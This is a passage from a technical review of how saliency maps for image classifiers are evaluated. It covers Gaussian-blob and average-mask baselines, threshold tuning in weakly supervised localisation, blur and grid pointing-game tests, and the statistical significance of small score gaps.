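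Other recent papers use different thresholds. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 and cuts it at 0.5. Its method, BiCAM, has the highest IoU on ImageNet, 0.5419, with a recall of 0.9288 and an F1 score of 0.6624. The recall and F1 together imply a precision near 0.5, and the masks are on average almost twice as large as the objects. The paper attributes the low precision to BiCAM keeping negative values, which makes the map cover more of the image.

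Newer masks are also replacing Guillaumin's. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) scores 13 saliency methods on 8 networks, using 1,000 validation images from ImageNet-S, a set of masks for photographs from the 1,000-class ImageNet contest. It normalises all maps in the same way. *HiLRP* (2026) also uses ImageNet-S, and warns that some transformers expect colour values between 0 and 1. Feeding them colours scaled for other networks severely lowers their accuracy and invalidates every map made from them.

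*DAVE* (2026) evaluates saliency maps without a mask or a threshold. One of its scores, the energy-based pointing game, is the share of the total saliency that falls inside the object's bounding box. Faint saliency across the background lowers this score, but leaving out part of the object does not, so a map consisting of a single bright pixel inside the box scores 100%. On the small grid, the sharp map scores 100% and the diffuse map 61%.

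## Gaussian maps and other baselines

An IoU of 57% is hard to judge without a baseline, which is a map that contains no information about the classifier and is scored in the same way as the real maps. The best-known baseline is the Gaussian blob, which in 2016 reached 81% of the best method's IoU. Researchers have also used boxes, averages of older masks, edge detectors, blank maps and maps from networks with random weights. A tie with a blob means something different from a tie with an edge detector, because only the edge detector uses the photograph.

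### The blob and its seeds

Cole, Wilber and colleagues (2022), in *On Label Granularity and Object Localization*, define the blob on a square grid of $M$ by $M$ pixels as

$$C_{i,j} = \exp\left(-\frac{(i-c)^2 + (j-c)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad c = \frac{M-1}{2}$$

The value at row $i$ and column $j$ depends only on the distance from the middle, and $\sigma$ sets how fast the value falls. They use $M = 224$ and $\sigma = M/4 = 56$ pixels.

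With Simonyan's quantile seeds, $\sigma$ makes no difference, because the Gaussian's value falls with distance from the centre at any width. The top 5% is always the 2,509 pixels closest to the centre, which form a disc with a radius of about 28 pixels. The bottom 30% is everything more than about 106 pixels from the centre, which consists of the four corners and the strips that join them, 6 pixels wide at the middle of each side. GrabCut therefore starts with the colours of the middle as its object and the colours of the corners and border as its background.

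The exception is an extremely narrow blob. With $\sigma = 1$ pixel, values beyond about 39 pixels are too small for double precision and round to zero. About 90% of the map is then tied at zero, which causes the same problem with the 30% quantile as the peaked map did. The number of pixels above a fixed cut-off, by contrast, always depends on the blob's width. A blob with $\sigma = 56$ has about 7,030 pixels above 0.7, and one with $\sigma = 28$ has a quarter as many.

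The blob's shape also matters if the photograph isn't square. In a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels, a round blob gives no background seeds along the middle 180 pixels of the top and bottom edges, because the left and right ends are farther from the centre. A blob stretched to fit the frame gives some background seeds there.

### Central objects and large objects

Centre bias is the tendency of photographed objects to lie near the middle of the image. In *What is a salient object?*, Borji (2014) examined it in several sets of photographs used to test models that predict which object stands out to people. He measured the distance from the centre of each object's bounding box to the centre of the image, and found an unusual peak near zero for MSRA-5K, a popular set. He then annotated two sets with busier scenes, Judd-A and Bruce-A, where objects lie farther from the centre. Even in Judd-A, the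 most salient object was at the centre in 667 pictures and off-centre in 223.

The average of all ground-truth masks, another fixed map, had an F-measure of 0.545 on MSRA-5K and beat three of the seven existing models there. It scored 0.361 on Judd-A and only 0.10 on Bruce-A. Borji attributes the drop on Bruce-A to objects being less central, but their size probably matters at least as much. He also reports the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random object pixel has a higher value than a random background pixel. This was almost the same on MSRA-5K (0.867) and Bruce-A (0.860), so the positions of the objects were still about as predictable. But the objects in Bruce-A are very small, so any central region big enough to cover them is mostly background.

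An example with discs shows how position and size interact. Suppose the object is a disc, and the tester thresholds the blob to a disc with a radius of 56 pixels, which covers 20% of a 224 by 224 image. The last column shows what happens to the foreground seeds if the tester uses quantile seeds instead of a threshold.

| Object's share of the image | Disc's IoU, object centred | Disc's IoU, object shifted by 28 pixels | Foreground seeds on the shifted object |
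|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 41% | 69% |
| 20% | 100% | 52% | nearly all |
| 40% | 49% | 48% | all |

For the middle object, a shift of an eighth of the image's width halves the plain disc's IoU, but nearly every foreground seed is still correct and no background seed lies on the object. GrabCut then has good colour models and can move the outline to the object. This is the main way a segmenter helps the blob, which only has to touch the object because the segmenter gets the shape from the photograph. Larger shifts remove this advantage. At 56 pixels, the disc's IoU with the middle object is 24%, and only 45% of the foreground seeds lie on the object.

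ImageNet's objects are often large. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, tested two boxes that ignore the picture, one of which was the box around the whole image. A box counted as correct if its IoU with one of the ground-truth boxes was above 50%. The whole-image box was wrong for 59.7% of the validation images. Its IoU with an object's box is the fraction of the image that the object's box covers, so the other 40.3% of images must each have an object whose box covers more than half of the image.

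Their other box sits in the middle and covers half of the image's area. It succeeds for any object box that has the same centre and shape and covers between a quarter and the whole of the image, which is a very wide range. Its error was 46.3%:

| Guess | Localisation error (%) |
|---|---|
| Dabkowski and Gal's own method | 36.9 |
| Feedback | 38.7 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 39.0 |
| Gradient | 41.7 |
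| Guided backpropagation | 42.0 |
| Optimised mask | 43.1 |
| Centred box | 46.3 |
| Class activation map | 48.1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 57.8 |

All the saliency methods explain the same classifier, GoogLeNet. The centred box beats two of them, and the gradient map, which takes a backward pass through the network, beats the box by only 4.6 points. However, the numbers for the other methods come from an earlier paper that tried several ways of thresholding their maps. Class activation maps also do much better against a central guess in later tests.

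### Choe's re-test of localisation methods

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020) makes the most thorough use of the Gaussian baseline. In weakly supervised object localisation, a network learns from class labels alone and then has to find the object. The field started with class activation maps, which tend to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a duck's face. Later methods try to spread the map over the whole object. Most hide parts of the image or of the network's features during training, so that the network has to use other parts. Papers up to 2019 reported large gains. On CUB, the share of images with both the right class and a good bounding box rose from 49.4% to 62.3%.

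Choe and colleagues argue that much of this progress came from tuning. A method needs a threshold to turn its map into a box, and choosing a good one requires photographs with known object positions, which the task is supposed to do without. One paper picked its threshold after looking at a few results, another ran a grid search, and several compared settings on the test images. Using a fixed threshold also favors some maps over others. With a threshold at 20% of the maximum, a map that spreads over the duck's body gives a bigger box than one that peaks on its face. If each map gets its own best threshold, the two boxes can be equally good.

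They also show that some supervision of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose 90% of patches of lake water come from photographs of ducks, but only 60% of patches of webbed feet do, because geese also have them. A perfect estimate of how strongly each patch indicates "duck" then ranks water above feet, and no threshold can keep the feet and drop the water. Photographs of lakes without ducks would help, and so would a few labelled positions.

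To solve this, they gave every method the same small set of images with known object positions for tuning, separate from the test images. They tried 30 random settings for each combination of method, network and dataset, and used scores that don't depend on a chosen threshold. For boxes, the score is the share of images in which the box has an IoU of at least 50% with the true one, at the single threshold that works best for the whole test set. For masks, it is average precision over all pixels. OpenImages here means 100 classes from a large collection of everyday photographs.

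*Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), an extended version by the same team, repeats the comparison with stricter scores. It averages box accuracy over IoU requirements of 30%, 50% and 70%, and scores CUB with masks instead of boxes, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable.

| | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First version** | | | |
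| Centred Gaussian | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| Class activation maps | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best of five newer methods | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Few-shot baseline | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |
| **Extended version** | | | |
| Centred Gaussian | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 |
| Class activation maps | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 |
| Best of five newer methods | 62.6 | 69.8 | 60.1 |
| Few-shot baseline | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 |

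Each figure is an average over three networks, and the best newer method differs from column to column. When the results are also averaged over the three datasets, the newer methods score between 1.1 points below and 0.2 points above class activation maps in the first version, and between 3.7 and 0.5 points below them in the extended version. The ImageNet test has 10,000 images, so each score there has a standard error of about half a point from the choice of images alone. A lead of 0.3 points is well within that error, while the 11-point lead of class activation maps over the blob is far larger.

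Individual results differed widely from the averages, in both directions. In the first version, a method called Hide-and-Seek gained 4.9 points on CUB with one network and lost 4.4 with another. The re-test may also have been unfair to some methods. On CUB, another method, ADL, did much worse than its own paper had reported (39.2% against 52.4% for class and box together), which Choe and colleagues attribute to shorter training. The re-test therefore doesn't prove that the newer ideas are useless, but the published gains are poor evidence for them. The re-test also provides no evidence about methods from after 2019.

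The few-shot baseline instead trains a small segmentation network directly on the tuning images. It beats class activation maps on all three datasets. On CUB, one labelled photograph per species was enough, probably because that makes 200 labelled birds. The network doesn't explain a classifier, so it isn't an alternative to a saliency method, but it shows how much information about position the tuning images contain. Without the tuning images, a method can easily score lower than the centred Gaussian, as 66% of the random settings in the first version did on CUB.

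### Gradient maps against the blob

The extended version also evaluated gradient-based saliency maps on OpenImages, where the blob scored 46.7. Averaged over three networks, the plain gradient scored 54.8, guided backpropagation 54.2 and Integrated Gradients 57.5, compared with 60.5 for class activation maps. SmoothGrad scored below the blob, averaging 45.7 for its plain version and 44.9 for its guided version over the same networks.

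The gradient and guided backpropagation nearly tie here, as they did in 2016 under the names SaliNet and DeSaliNet. Mahendran and Vedaldi had suspected that GrabCut favours the more diffuse map, but this test doesn't use GrabCut. Choe and colleagues blurred all the gradient maps heavily and scored only the order of the pixels, which removes most of the difference in sharpness. If the sharper map contained better information about the object's position, it should have scored higher. It didn't, which supports the other explanation, that the two maps contain much the same information about position.

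The heavy blur may itself have raised the scores, though. The amount of blur was chosen because more of it improved localisation. If the program treats everything outside the frame as zero, blurring darkens the border and moves the brightness towards the middle, so any map starts to resemble the Gaussian blob. Blurring random noise the same way would show how large this effect is.

### When the width matters again

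Choe and colleagues set the blob's standard deviation to 1, without giving a unit, and say the choice doesn't affect the scores. This is true as long as the tester can try every threshold, because some threshold will then produce any given central disc or box.

Cole and colleagues point out that real programs test only a fixed list of thresholds. Their program stretches each map to the range 0 to 1, then applies 1,000 evenly spaced thresholds across that range. If the blob's width is 1 pixel, the lowest threshold above zero gives a box only about 8 pixels wide, a threshold of zero gives the whole image, and no threshold gives a size in between. Covering the range of real object sizes requires a blob width of at least about 30 pixels. At 56 pixels, the list includes several thresholds for every pixel of box size.

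The next table compares their blob with class activation maps from one network. They measured the blob's scores and the 60.2 on iNatLoc500 themselves, and took the other three scores for class activation maps from Choe and colleagues:

| | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | iNatLoc500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred Gaussian | 53.4 | 56.8 | 46.0 | 42.8 |
| Class activation maps | 63.7 | 63.0 | 58.5 | 60.2 |
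| Difference | 10.3 | 6.2 | 12.5 | 17.4 |

On ImageNet, Cole and colleagues' blob scores 4.5 points more than Choe's on what is nominally the same measure. The width probably doesn't explain this difference unless Choe's blob was extremely narrow. The shape might explain it, because Cole and colleagues always draw the blob on a square, and they note that the earlier papers don't fully specify their blobs. The difference is far larger than the gaps between most of the localisation methods, so a paper that uses this baseline should print the blob's formula.

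iNatLoc500 is Cole's own set, with photographs of 500 animal species from a website for amateur naturalists. Class activation maps do about as well on it as on the others, but the blob does considerably worse. The selection of the images may have contributed, since Cole and colleagues removed every photograph in which the animal's box took up more than 96% of the width or height. Extreme close-ups are the easiest pictures for a central guess.

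### The average mask in chest X-rays

Medical images are even more alike than photographs, because radiographers position patients in a standard way. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, therefore made a baseline for each disease by averaging all the masks or boxes from the training and validation images. They used masks for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and boxes for pneumonia. They then scored each average map against every test image for that disease, using the area under the precision-recall curve.

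| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients, the weakest of eight methods | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average training mask or box | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| XRAI, the strongest of the eight | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to find the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI did significantly better than the average map. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and a combination of the two did not differ significantly from the average map, and the other four methods did worse. A doctor who always looked where pneumothorax usually appears would do at least as well as one following most of these maps.

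The average map is a harder baseline to beat than a Gaussian because it is built from thousands of annotated images. A saliency method that scores below it may still provide information about the individual patient that the average can't contain, such as which lung is affected. But the result does rule out using the saliency map by itself to find the disease, and Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained for that purpose instead.

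### Edge detectors and blank maps

An edge detector marks places where brightness or colour changes quickly. It uses the photograph but no classifier, so it is the right baseline for methods with sharp maps. If guided backpropagation scores no better than an edge detector, the edges in its maps may come from the photograph alone. A blank map, which is zero everywhere, uses neither the photograph nor a classifier.

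Casper and colleagues tried both in 2023 on networks with a trojan, a planted fault that makes the network give a particular answer whenever a certain trigger appears in the image. Because the trigger causes the answer, its area serves as the ground truth. They tested 16 saliency methods from Captum, a free software library, and measured the average difference per pixel (the L1 distance) between each map and the ground truth. Most methods beat the edge detector most of the time, but all except the occlusion method that Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2013 lost to the blank map almost every time.

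This sounds worse than it is, because the score unusually favors a blank map. If the trigger is a patch of 30 by 30 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, it covers 1.8% of the area. A blank map is wrong only on the patch, so its average difference is 0.018. A map that is 1 on the patch and 0.05 everywhere else has an average difference of $0.982 \times 0.05 \approx 0.049$, nearly three times as large, even though any threshold between 0.05 and 1 gives it an IoU of 100%. A map can also beat the blank map while missing almost all of the trigger, for example if it has one bright pixel on the trigger and zeros elsewhere.

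A blank map is a strong baseline for the L1 distance but useless for object IoU, where it scores zero. Testers therefore have to choose a baseline that suits the score. For pixel accuracy, a blank map is worth including whenever the objects are small.

### Untrained networks and swapped maps

A blob differs from a real saliency map in many ways besides ignoring the classifier. For example, it is perfectly smooth, which may raise its segmentation score. A closer match is a map made by the same saliency method, for the same photograph, but from a network with random weights. This network has learned nothing, so its map can only reflect the photograph, the method and the network's structure. The map would still include the fading towards the sides that Mahendran and Vedaldi saw with random weights.

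Arun and colleagues randomised a trained network layer by layer, starting at the output. For pneumothorax, six of the eight saliency methods located the disease better on the trained network than on the random one. The other two, SmoothGrad and its combination with Integrated Gradients, showed no significant difference. For pneumonia, these two methods did better on the random network, and Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did about equally well on both. What these four methods' maps show about the position of pneumonia therefore doesn't come from what the network learned.

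An earlier short paper by the same group, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), measured the Dice overlap with the pneumonia boxes during the same procedure. Grad-CAM's overlap fell a great deal, while the overlap of the plain gradient, smoothed Integrated Gradients and XRAI hardly changed. Retraining the network on randomly flipped labels gave a similar result. This is somewhat at odds with the later paper, which found a significant advantage for the trained network with the plain gradient and XRAI. But the two papers use different scores, and a significant difference can still be small.

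The swapped-map test keeps the trained network but changes the photograph. The tester uses the map for one image to segment another and scores the result against the second image's mask. The swapped map is as sharp, bright and central as the method's maps usually are, but it contains no information about the photograph it is used to segment. If the method's score barely falls after the swap, most of the score comes from the typical shape of its maps, much as a blob's score comes from its fixed shape. The test is stricter when it swaps maps only between different classes, because two photographs of racing cars, for example, are likely to have similar outlines. In chest X-rays, a swapped map may still score well for the same reason that the average mask does.

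Arun and colleagues used pairs of maps in a related way. For each method, they took 50 random pairs and measured how alike the two maps were using structural similarity (SSIM), an index that is 1 for identical images. They then required that randomising the network change a map at least as much as switching to another patient's X-ray would. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and their combination met this requirement for both diseases. The other five methods failed for pneumothorax, and two of the eight failed for pneumonia. XRAI failed for both, although it was the best at finding the disease, and much of that success may come from how it divides the X-ray into regions. Because this test only compares maps with each other, a tester who wants a segmentation score for a swapped map has to run that map through the segmenter.

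### What a strong baseline means

If the Gaussian blob scores well, the test discriminates poorly between saliency methods. On ImageNet, in Choe's first version, the blob scores 52.5, class activation maps score 63.5, and a network trained on labelled boxes scores 66.3. A much better saliency method might therefore gain only a few points over class activation maps, and such a gain is hard to tell apart from differences in thresholds, tuning or the choice of images.

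A strong baseline makes differences between the methods above it harder to detect, but the test can sometimes still show them. Cole and colleagues trained networks on broader labels, such as an animal's order instead of its species. On iNatLoc500, this raised the score of class activation maps from 60.2 to 65.4, while repeated runs with the same settings varied by less than a point. On CUB, where the baseline blob is only 6.2 points behind, broader labels still raised the score by 4.4 points.

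Defenders of a method that ties with the blob can reply that the object is often in the middle, and that if the classifier uses it, a faithful map will look like a blob. Dabkowski and Gal have some evidence that classifiers rely on the middle. They cut out the central half of each ImageNet photograph, enlarged it and gave it to GoogLeNet. The network's average loss, which is lower when it gives the right class a higher probability, fell slightly, from 1.366 for the whole photograph to about 1.338. So on average the network did not need the outer half, although enlarging the object may have helped enough to hide the loss of some useful context.

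The reply works only for photographs with a central object, where the blob and a good map should agree. Suppose 80 of 100 photographs have a central object, and the blob gets an IoU of 55% on those and 10% on the other 20, for an average of 46%. A saliency method that gets 46% on every photograph has the same average, but it beats the blob by 36 points wherever the object is off-centre. A second method that matches the blob on both groups would also average 46%, although only the first method finds objects that the blob misses.

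## Designing a comparison that separates the map from the segmenter

A segmentation score measures a saliency map and a segmenter together. To find out what the map contributed, the tester has to change one while keeping the other fixed, and run baselines through the same steps.

### The protocol

1. Decide what the comparison is for. If the aim is good outlines, the segmenter is part of the product, and the tester can tune it separately for each saliency method. If the aim is to learn which map contains more information about the object's position, every map should get the same segmenters and the same tuning effort. The tester should also write down the main score, its formula and the class to explain before seeing any results.
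2. Set aside some annotated images for choosing thresholds, seed shares and blur widths, and leave them out of the reported scores.
3. Run every map through several segmenters that use different properties of it, such as a plain threshold, superpixels, GrabCut and Segment Anything.
4. Run every baseline through the same segmenters with the same tuning. The Gaussian blob and the swapped map are the minimum, and sharp maps also need an edge detector.
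5. Score each map before segmentation as well as after. Average precision needs no threshold. A plain threshold chosen on the held-out images gives an IoU, which is easier to compare with the IoU after GrabCut.
6. Report the scores by object size and by the object's distance from the centre. Splitting ImageNet-Segmentation into thirds on both gives nine groups of about 475 images if they come out even, so the scores in each group are about three times as uncertain as the overall score.

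The second step works because settings that do well on held-out images usually do well on the test images too. Choe and colleagues ranked 30 settings for each localisation method on both sets, and Kendall's τ between the two rankings averaged 0.92 to 0.94, depending on the method. They also found that the best threshold varies greatly with the dataset and the network.

Testers who can't spare annotated images may be able to choose a threshold using automatically generated annotations. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) generates rough bounding boxes from class labels alone and uses them to choose a single threshold. This threshold gave accuracy comparable to that of thresholds tuned on the test set. The result is for bounding boxes, and the approach may work less well for masks.

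### A score corrected for the baseline

The simplest way to take account of the baseline is to ask how much of the remaining distance to a perfect mask the saliency map covers:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{IoU}_{\text{map}} - \text{IoU}_{\text{baseline}}}{1 - \text{IoU}_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A map that ties with the baseline scores 0, a perfect mask scores 1, and a map that does worse than the baseline has a negative score. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's test with AlexNet, where the blob's IoU was 46.27%, SaliNet gets

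$$\frac{0.5707 - 0.4627}{1 - 0.4627} \approx 0.20$$

while DeSaliNet gets 0.17 and DeConvNet 0.04. The raw scores of SaliNet and DeConvNet, 57% and 48%, look fairly close, but the corrected scores differ by a factor of about five.

That factor depends heavily on the baseline. With Guillaumin's central rectangle, which scored 24.0%, SaliNet would get 0.44 and DeConvNet 0.32. The choice of score matters too. On pixel accuracy, DeConvNet's corrected score against the blob is −0.15.

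The formula also assumes that GrabCut can produce a perfect mask. If it could reach only 70% on these photographs even with ideal seeds, SaliNet would have achieved 46% of the possible improvement, not 20%. The tester can estimate this limit by running GrabCut with seeds taken from the ground-truth masks.

The corrected score is an average, so it doesn't show on which photographs a map scores higher than the blob. Computing it separately for each photograph doesn't help, because the denominator can be tiny. If the blob gets 95% on one photograph and the map gets 85%, the corrected score is −2, and a few such cases can dominate the average. It is better to correct the mean scores for each group of object sizes and distances, and to report the raw scores alongside them.

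### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. Map A is diffuse, map B is sharp and mostly on the object, and map C highlights edges throughout the photograph. Each cell gives the mean IoU, with the corrected score in brackets.

| | Plain threshold | Superpixels | GrabCut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 45% (0.17) | 51% (0.18) | 57% (0.20) |
| Map B | 33% (−0.02) | 50% (0.17) | 55% (0.17) |
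| Map C | 25% (−0.14) | 38% (−0.03) | 48% (0.04) |
| Gaussian blob | 34% | 40% | 46% |

Map A scores 11 points higher than the blob with every segmenter, and that lead comes from the map. GrabCut accounts for the map's rise from 45% to 57%, since it raises the blob by the same 12 points. The corrected score still increases from 0.17 to 0.20, but only because the blob's higher score under GrabCut leaves less room for improvement. A small change in the corrected score between segmenters therefore doesn't mean that the map suits one of them better.

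Map B scores below the blob with a plain threshold but 9 or 10 points above it with the other two segmenters. It evidently contains information about the object that a threshold can't use, perhaps because its bright lines leave the inside of the object dark. A paper that used only the threshold would report that A leads B by 12 points, and one that used only superpixels would report a 1-point lead. Most of the 12-point lead therefore comes from the way the threshold handles B.

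Map C scores 9 points below the blob with a threshold and 2 points above it with GrabCut, so the tester can't say whether C is better or worse than the blob without naming the segmenter. GrabCut also narrows the gap between the best and worst maps, which is 20 points with a threshold, 13 with superpixels and 9 with GrabCut. A tester who uses only GrabCut therefore needs more images to tell them apart.

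### The blur test

The table doesn't show whether map B does badly with a threshold because it is sharp or for some other reason. To find out, the tester smooths every map with the same series of Gaussian filters, with standard deviations of, say, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, and repeats the test at each width. If A stays far ahead of B at every width, B's sharpness doesn't explain the gap. If blurring by 8 pixels raises B's threshold score from 33% to 44% and leaves A at 45%, sharpness explains nearly all of the gap.

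Three details can spoil this test:

- If the program fills the area outside the frame with zeros, blurred maps drift towards a central blob. Dividing the blurred map by an equally blurred image of ones corrects this.
- Two neighbouring pixels with values 1 and −1 average to 0 if the tester blurs before taking magnitudes, and to 1 if the tester blurs afterwards. The order has to be the same for every gradient map.
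- A very wide blur makes all maps look alike, so a tie at the widest setting means little.

### Blurred maps on a grid of photographs

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, measured the effect of blurring with a test that uses no segmenter. They took the grid pointing game from earlier work by Böhle and colleagues. It joins four photographs of different classes into one image, two by two, and computes a saliency map for one of the classes. The score for photograph $i$ is the share of the positive saliency that falls in its cell:

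$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} \sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

Here $x_i$ is the cell containing photograph $i$, and $A^+(p)$ is the saliency of pixel $p$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform one scores 0.25. A Gaussian blob in the middle of the grid also scores 0.25 because it covers all four cells equally, so it loses the advantage that centre bias gives it in a segmentation test.

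Rao and colleagues used two networks, VGG11 and Resnet18, and only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. They made 2,000 maps per method. Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's value by its derivative did poorly at first. Their positive saliency was nearly as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it.

On VGG11, Gaussian smoothing improved both methods, and wider filters helped more. With the widest filter, a standard deviation of about 64 pixels on a 448 by 448 image, Integrated Gradients scored higher than Grad-CAM. On Resnet18, Integrated Gradients improved similarly, but the simpler method did not. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was Resnet18's batch normalisation layers, which centre the values passing through the network and so scramble their signs. When they added such layers to VGG11, smoothing no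 longer gave the simpler method a systematic gain. Smoothing doesn't automatically raise every map's score, so it is useful as a test.

Rao and colleagues also checked whether the blurred maps succeed and fail on the same images as Grad-CAM. The table gives the rank correlation between the two methods' grid scores, where 1 means that both rank the images identically. The filter used for blurring has a standard deviation of a quarter of its width.

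| Filter width in pixels | None | 9 | 17 | 33 | 65 | 129 | 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, VGG11 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Gradients, Resnet18 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Value times derivative, VGG11 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Value times derivative, Resnet18 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

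Smoothing thus removes much of the apparent disagreement between Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. The gain may be smaller in a segmentation test, because Rao and colleagues blurred signed maps. Blurring these cancels positive and negative noise, and the remaining positive values gather in the right cell. Simonyan's gradient map contains only magnitudes, so blurring it can't cancel anything.

### Comparing methods at the same layer

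Grad-CAM normally starts from the last convolutional layer, so it explains only the short part of the network after that layer. Gradient maps go back to the pixels, which is much harder. Rao and colleagues therefore applied every method at the pixels, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients and the simpler method did about as well as Grad-CAM. At the pixels, Grad-CAM and most related methods highlighted edges in all four cells, and their median scores were below that of a uniform map.

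Much of the usual gap between Grad-CAM and gradient maps comes from the layer each method uses, not from its formula. Maps from the last layer are coarser, so moving a method there also changes how smooth its maps are. A comparison of formulas should include at least one run in which all the methods start from the same layer.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) extends the work to seven networks and finds the same pattern, except that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did well at every layer. This is probably because the propagation rule used favours positive contributions, and the grid score counts only those. Other LRP rules gave very different results.

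Even on a grid, saliency in the wrong cell isn't always a mistake, because the network may use two cells that show similar breeds of dog. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second version in which each cell has its own classifier output, with no connection to the other cells, so any saliency in another cell is certainly wrong. They put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. Gradient-based methods were nearly perfect on this version, because the derivatives for unconnected cells are zero. Grad-CAM highlighted both corners, although only one could affect the output. It applies a single weight to each unit's whole activation grid, so it can't separate the two corners. The methods that look best on ordinary photographs don't always reflect the network's connections.

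### The same problem in occlusion tests

Smoothing also affects scores that use no object mask. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method*, studied methods that hide patches of a photograph and watch how the classifier's output changes. "Segmentation" in their title means dividing the photograph into these patches, not outlining the object. The methods differ in how they divide the photograph, which combinations of patches they hide, how they compute a patch's importance and whether they smooth the result. Papers usually present all these choices together under one name, which makes it hard to tell which choice produced a good score.

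Pihlgren and Främling separated the packages into their components and tested over 300 combinations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, running the networks close to a billion times. To score a map, they covered the photograph in steps, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important. The score is the difference between the average outputs for the class in the two orders, which is large for a good map. The table gives some of the average scores in percentage points. SHAP, like LIME, fits a linear model to the outputs. PDA uses the average drop in output when a patch is hidden, and RISE uses the average output when the patch is visible.

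| Patches and values | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid, one value per patch | 14.9 | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| Square grid, smoothed | 16.5 | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| Superpixels, one value per patch | 17.1 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| Superpixels, smoothed | 17.6 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

Changing the formula moves the score by at most 1.3 points within a row. Replacing an unsmoothed grid with smoothed superpixels adds 2.7 to 3.7 points with any formula. The choice of which patches to hide makes an even bigger difference. With 4,000 or 8,000 samples, PDA scored 25.6 using random combinations and 14.7 using combinations in a fixed order that starts with nearly all patches hidden or nearly all visible.

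The formula does matter in some cases. With only 50 random samples, LIME and SHAP scored 6.8 and the other two scored 16.0. But we can learn little about the formulas by comparing two published packages that each use their own patches and smoothing. The same problem arises when we compare saliency methods that each come with their own threshold or segmenter.

### Judging small gaps

The mean IoU also depends on which photographs happen to be in the test set. If IoU varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 25 points, which is an assumption, the standard error of a mean over 4,276 images is

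$$\frac{25}{\sqrt{4276}} \approx 0.38 \text{ points}$$

Comparing two methods as if they had used different photographs gives a standard error of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.38 \approx 0.54$ points for the gap between them. But both methods use the same photographs, and a hard photograph tends to lower both scores. The tester should therefore subtract one method's IoU from the other's on each photograph and use the standard deviation of those differences. If $r$ is the correlation between the two methods' scores and both vary by 25 points, the standard error of the gap is

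$$\frac{25\sqrt{2(1-r)}}{\sqrt{4276}}$$

| Correlation between the methods' scores | Standard error of the gap | 1.50-point gap (AlexNet) | 0.08-point gap (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 2.8 standard errors | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 8.8 | 0.5 |

The last two columns apply this to SaliNet's leads over DeSaliNet in 2016. A common rule is to take a gap seriously if it exceeds two standard errors. Only the AlexNet gap does so whatever the correlation. Whether a gap of about half a point to a point passes depends on the correlation, which the tester can calculate only by keeping the scores for each photograph. Readers cannot run this check on papers that publish only averages.

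These standard errors are somewhat too small, because the images aren't fully independent. ImageNet-Segmentation has up to ten photographs from each of 445 classes, and a method that does well on one photograph of a barbell may do well on the others. In the extreme case where all photographs of a class give the same difference, there are effectively only 445 observations, and every standard error triples. Resampling whole classes instead of single photographs accounts for this dependence.

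The number of comparisons also matters, because nine methods make 36 pairs, and about two of those would pass the two-standard-error rule by luck even if all nine methods were equally good. The rule also doesn't account for variation from retraining the network. To measure that, the tester needs to train several networks.

### Whether the photographs agree

A gap can be statistically solid and still be of little use for the next photograph. If SaliNet leads by 1.5 points on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, it wins on only about 53% of photographs, assuming a bell-shaped distribution. Krippendorff's α measures this kind of agreement. Each photograph ranks the saliency methods by their scores, and

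$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between those rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, note that values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest α that they found for scores based on deleting pixels was 0.48.

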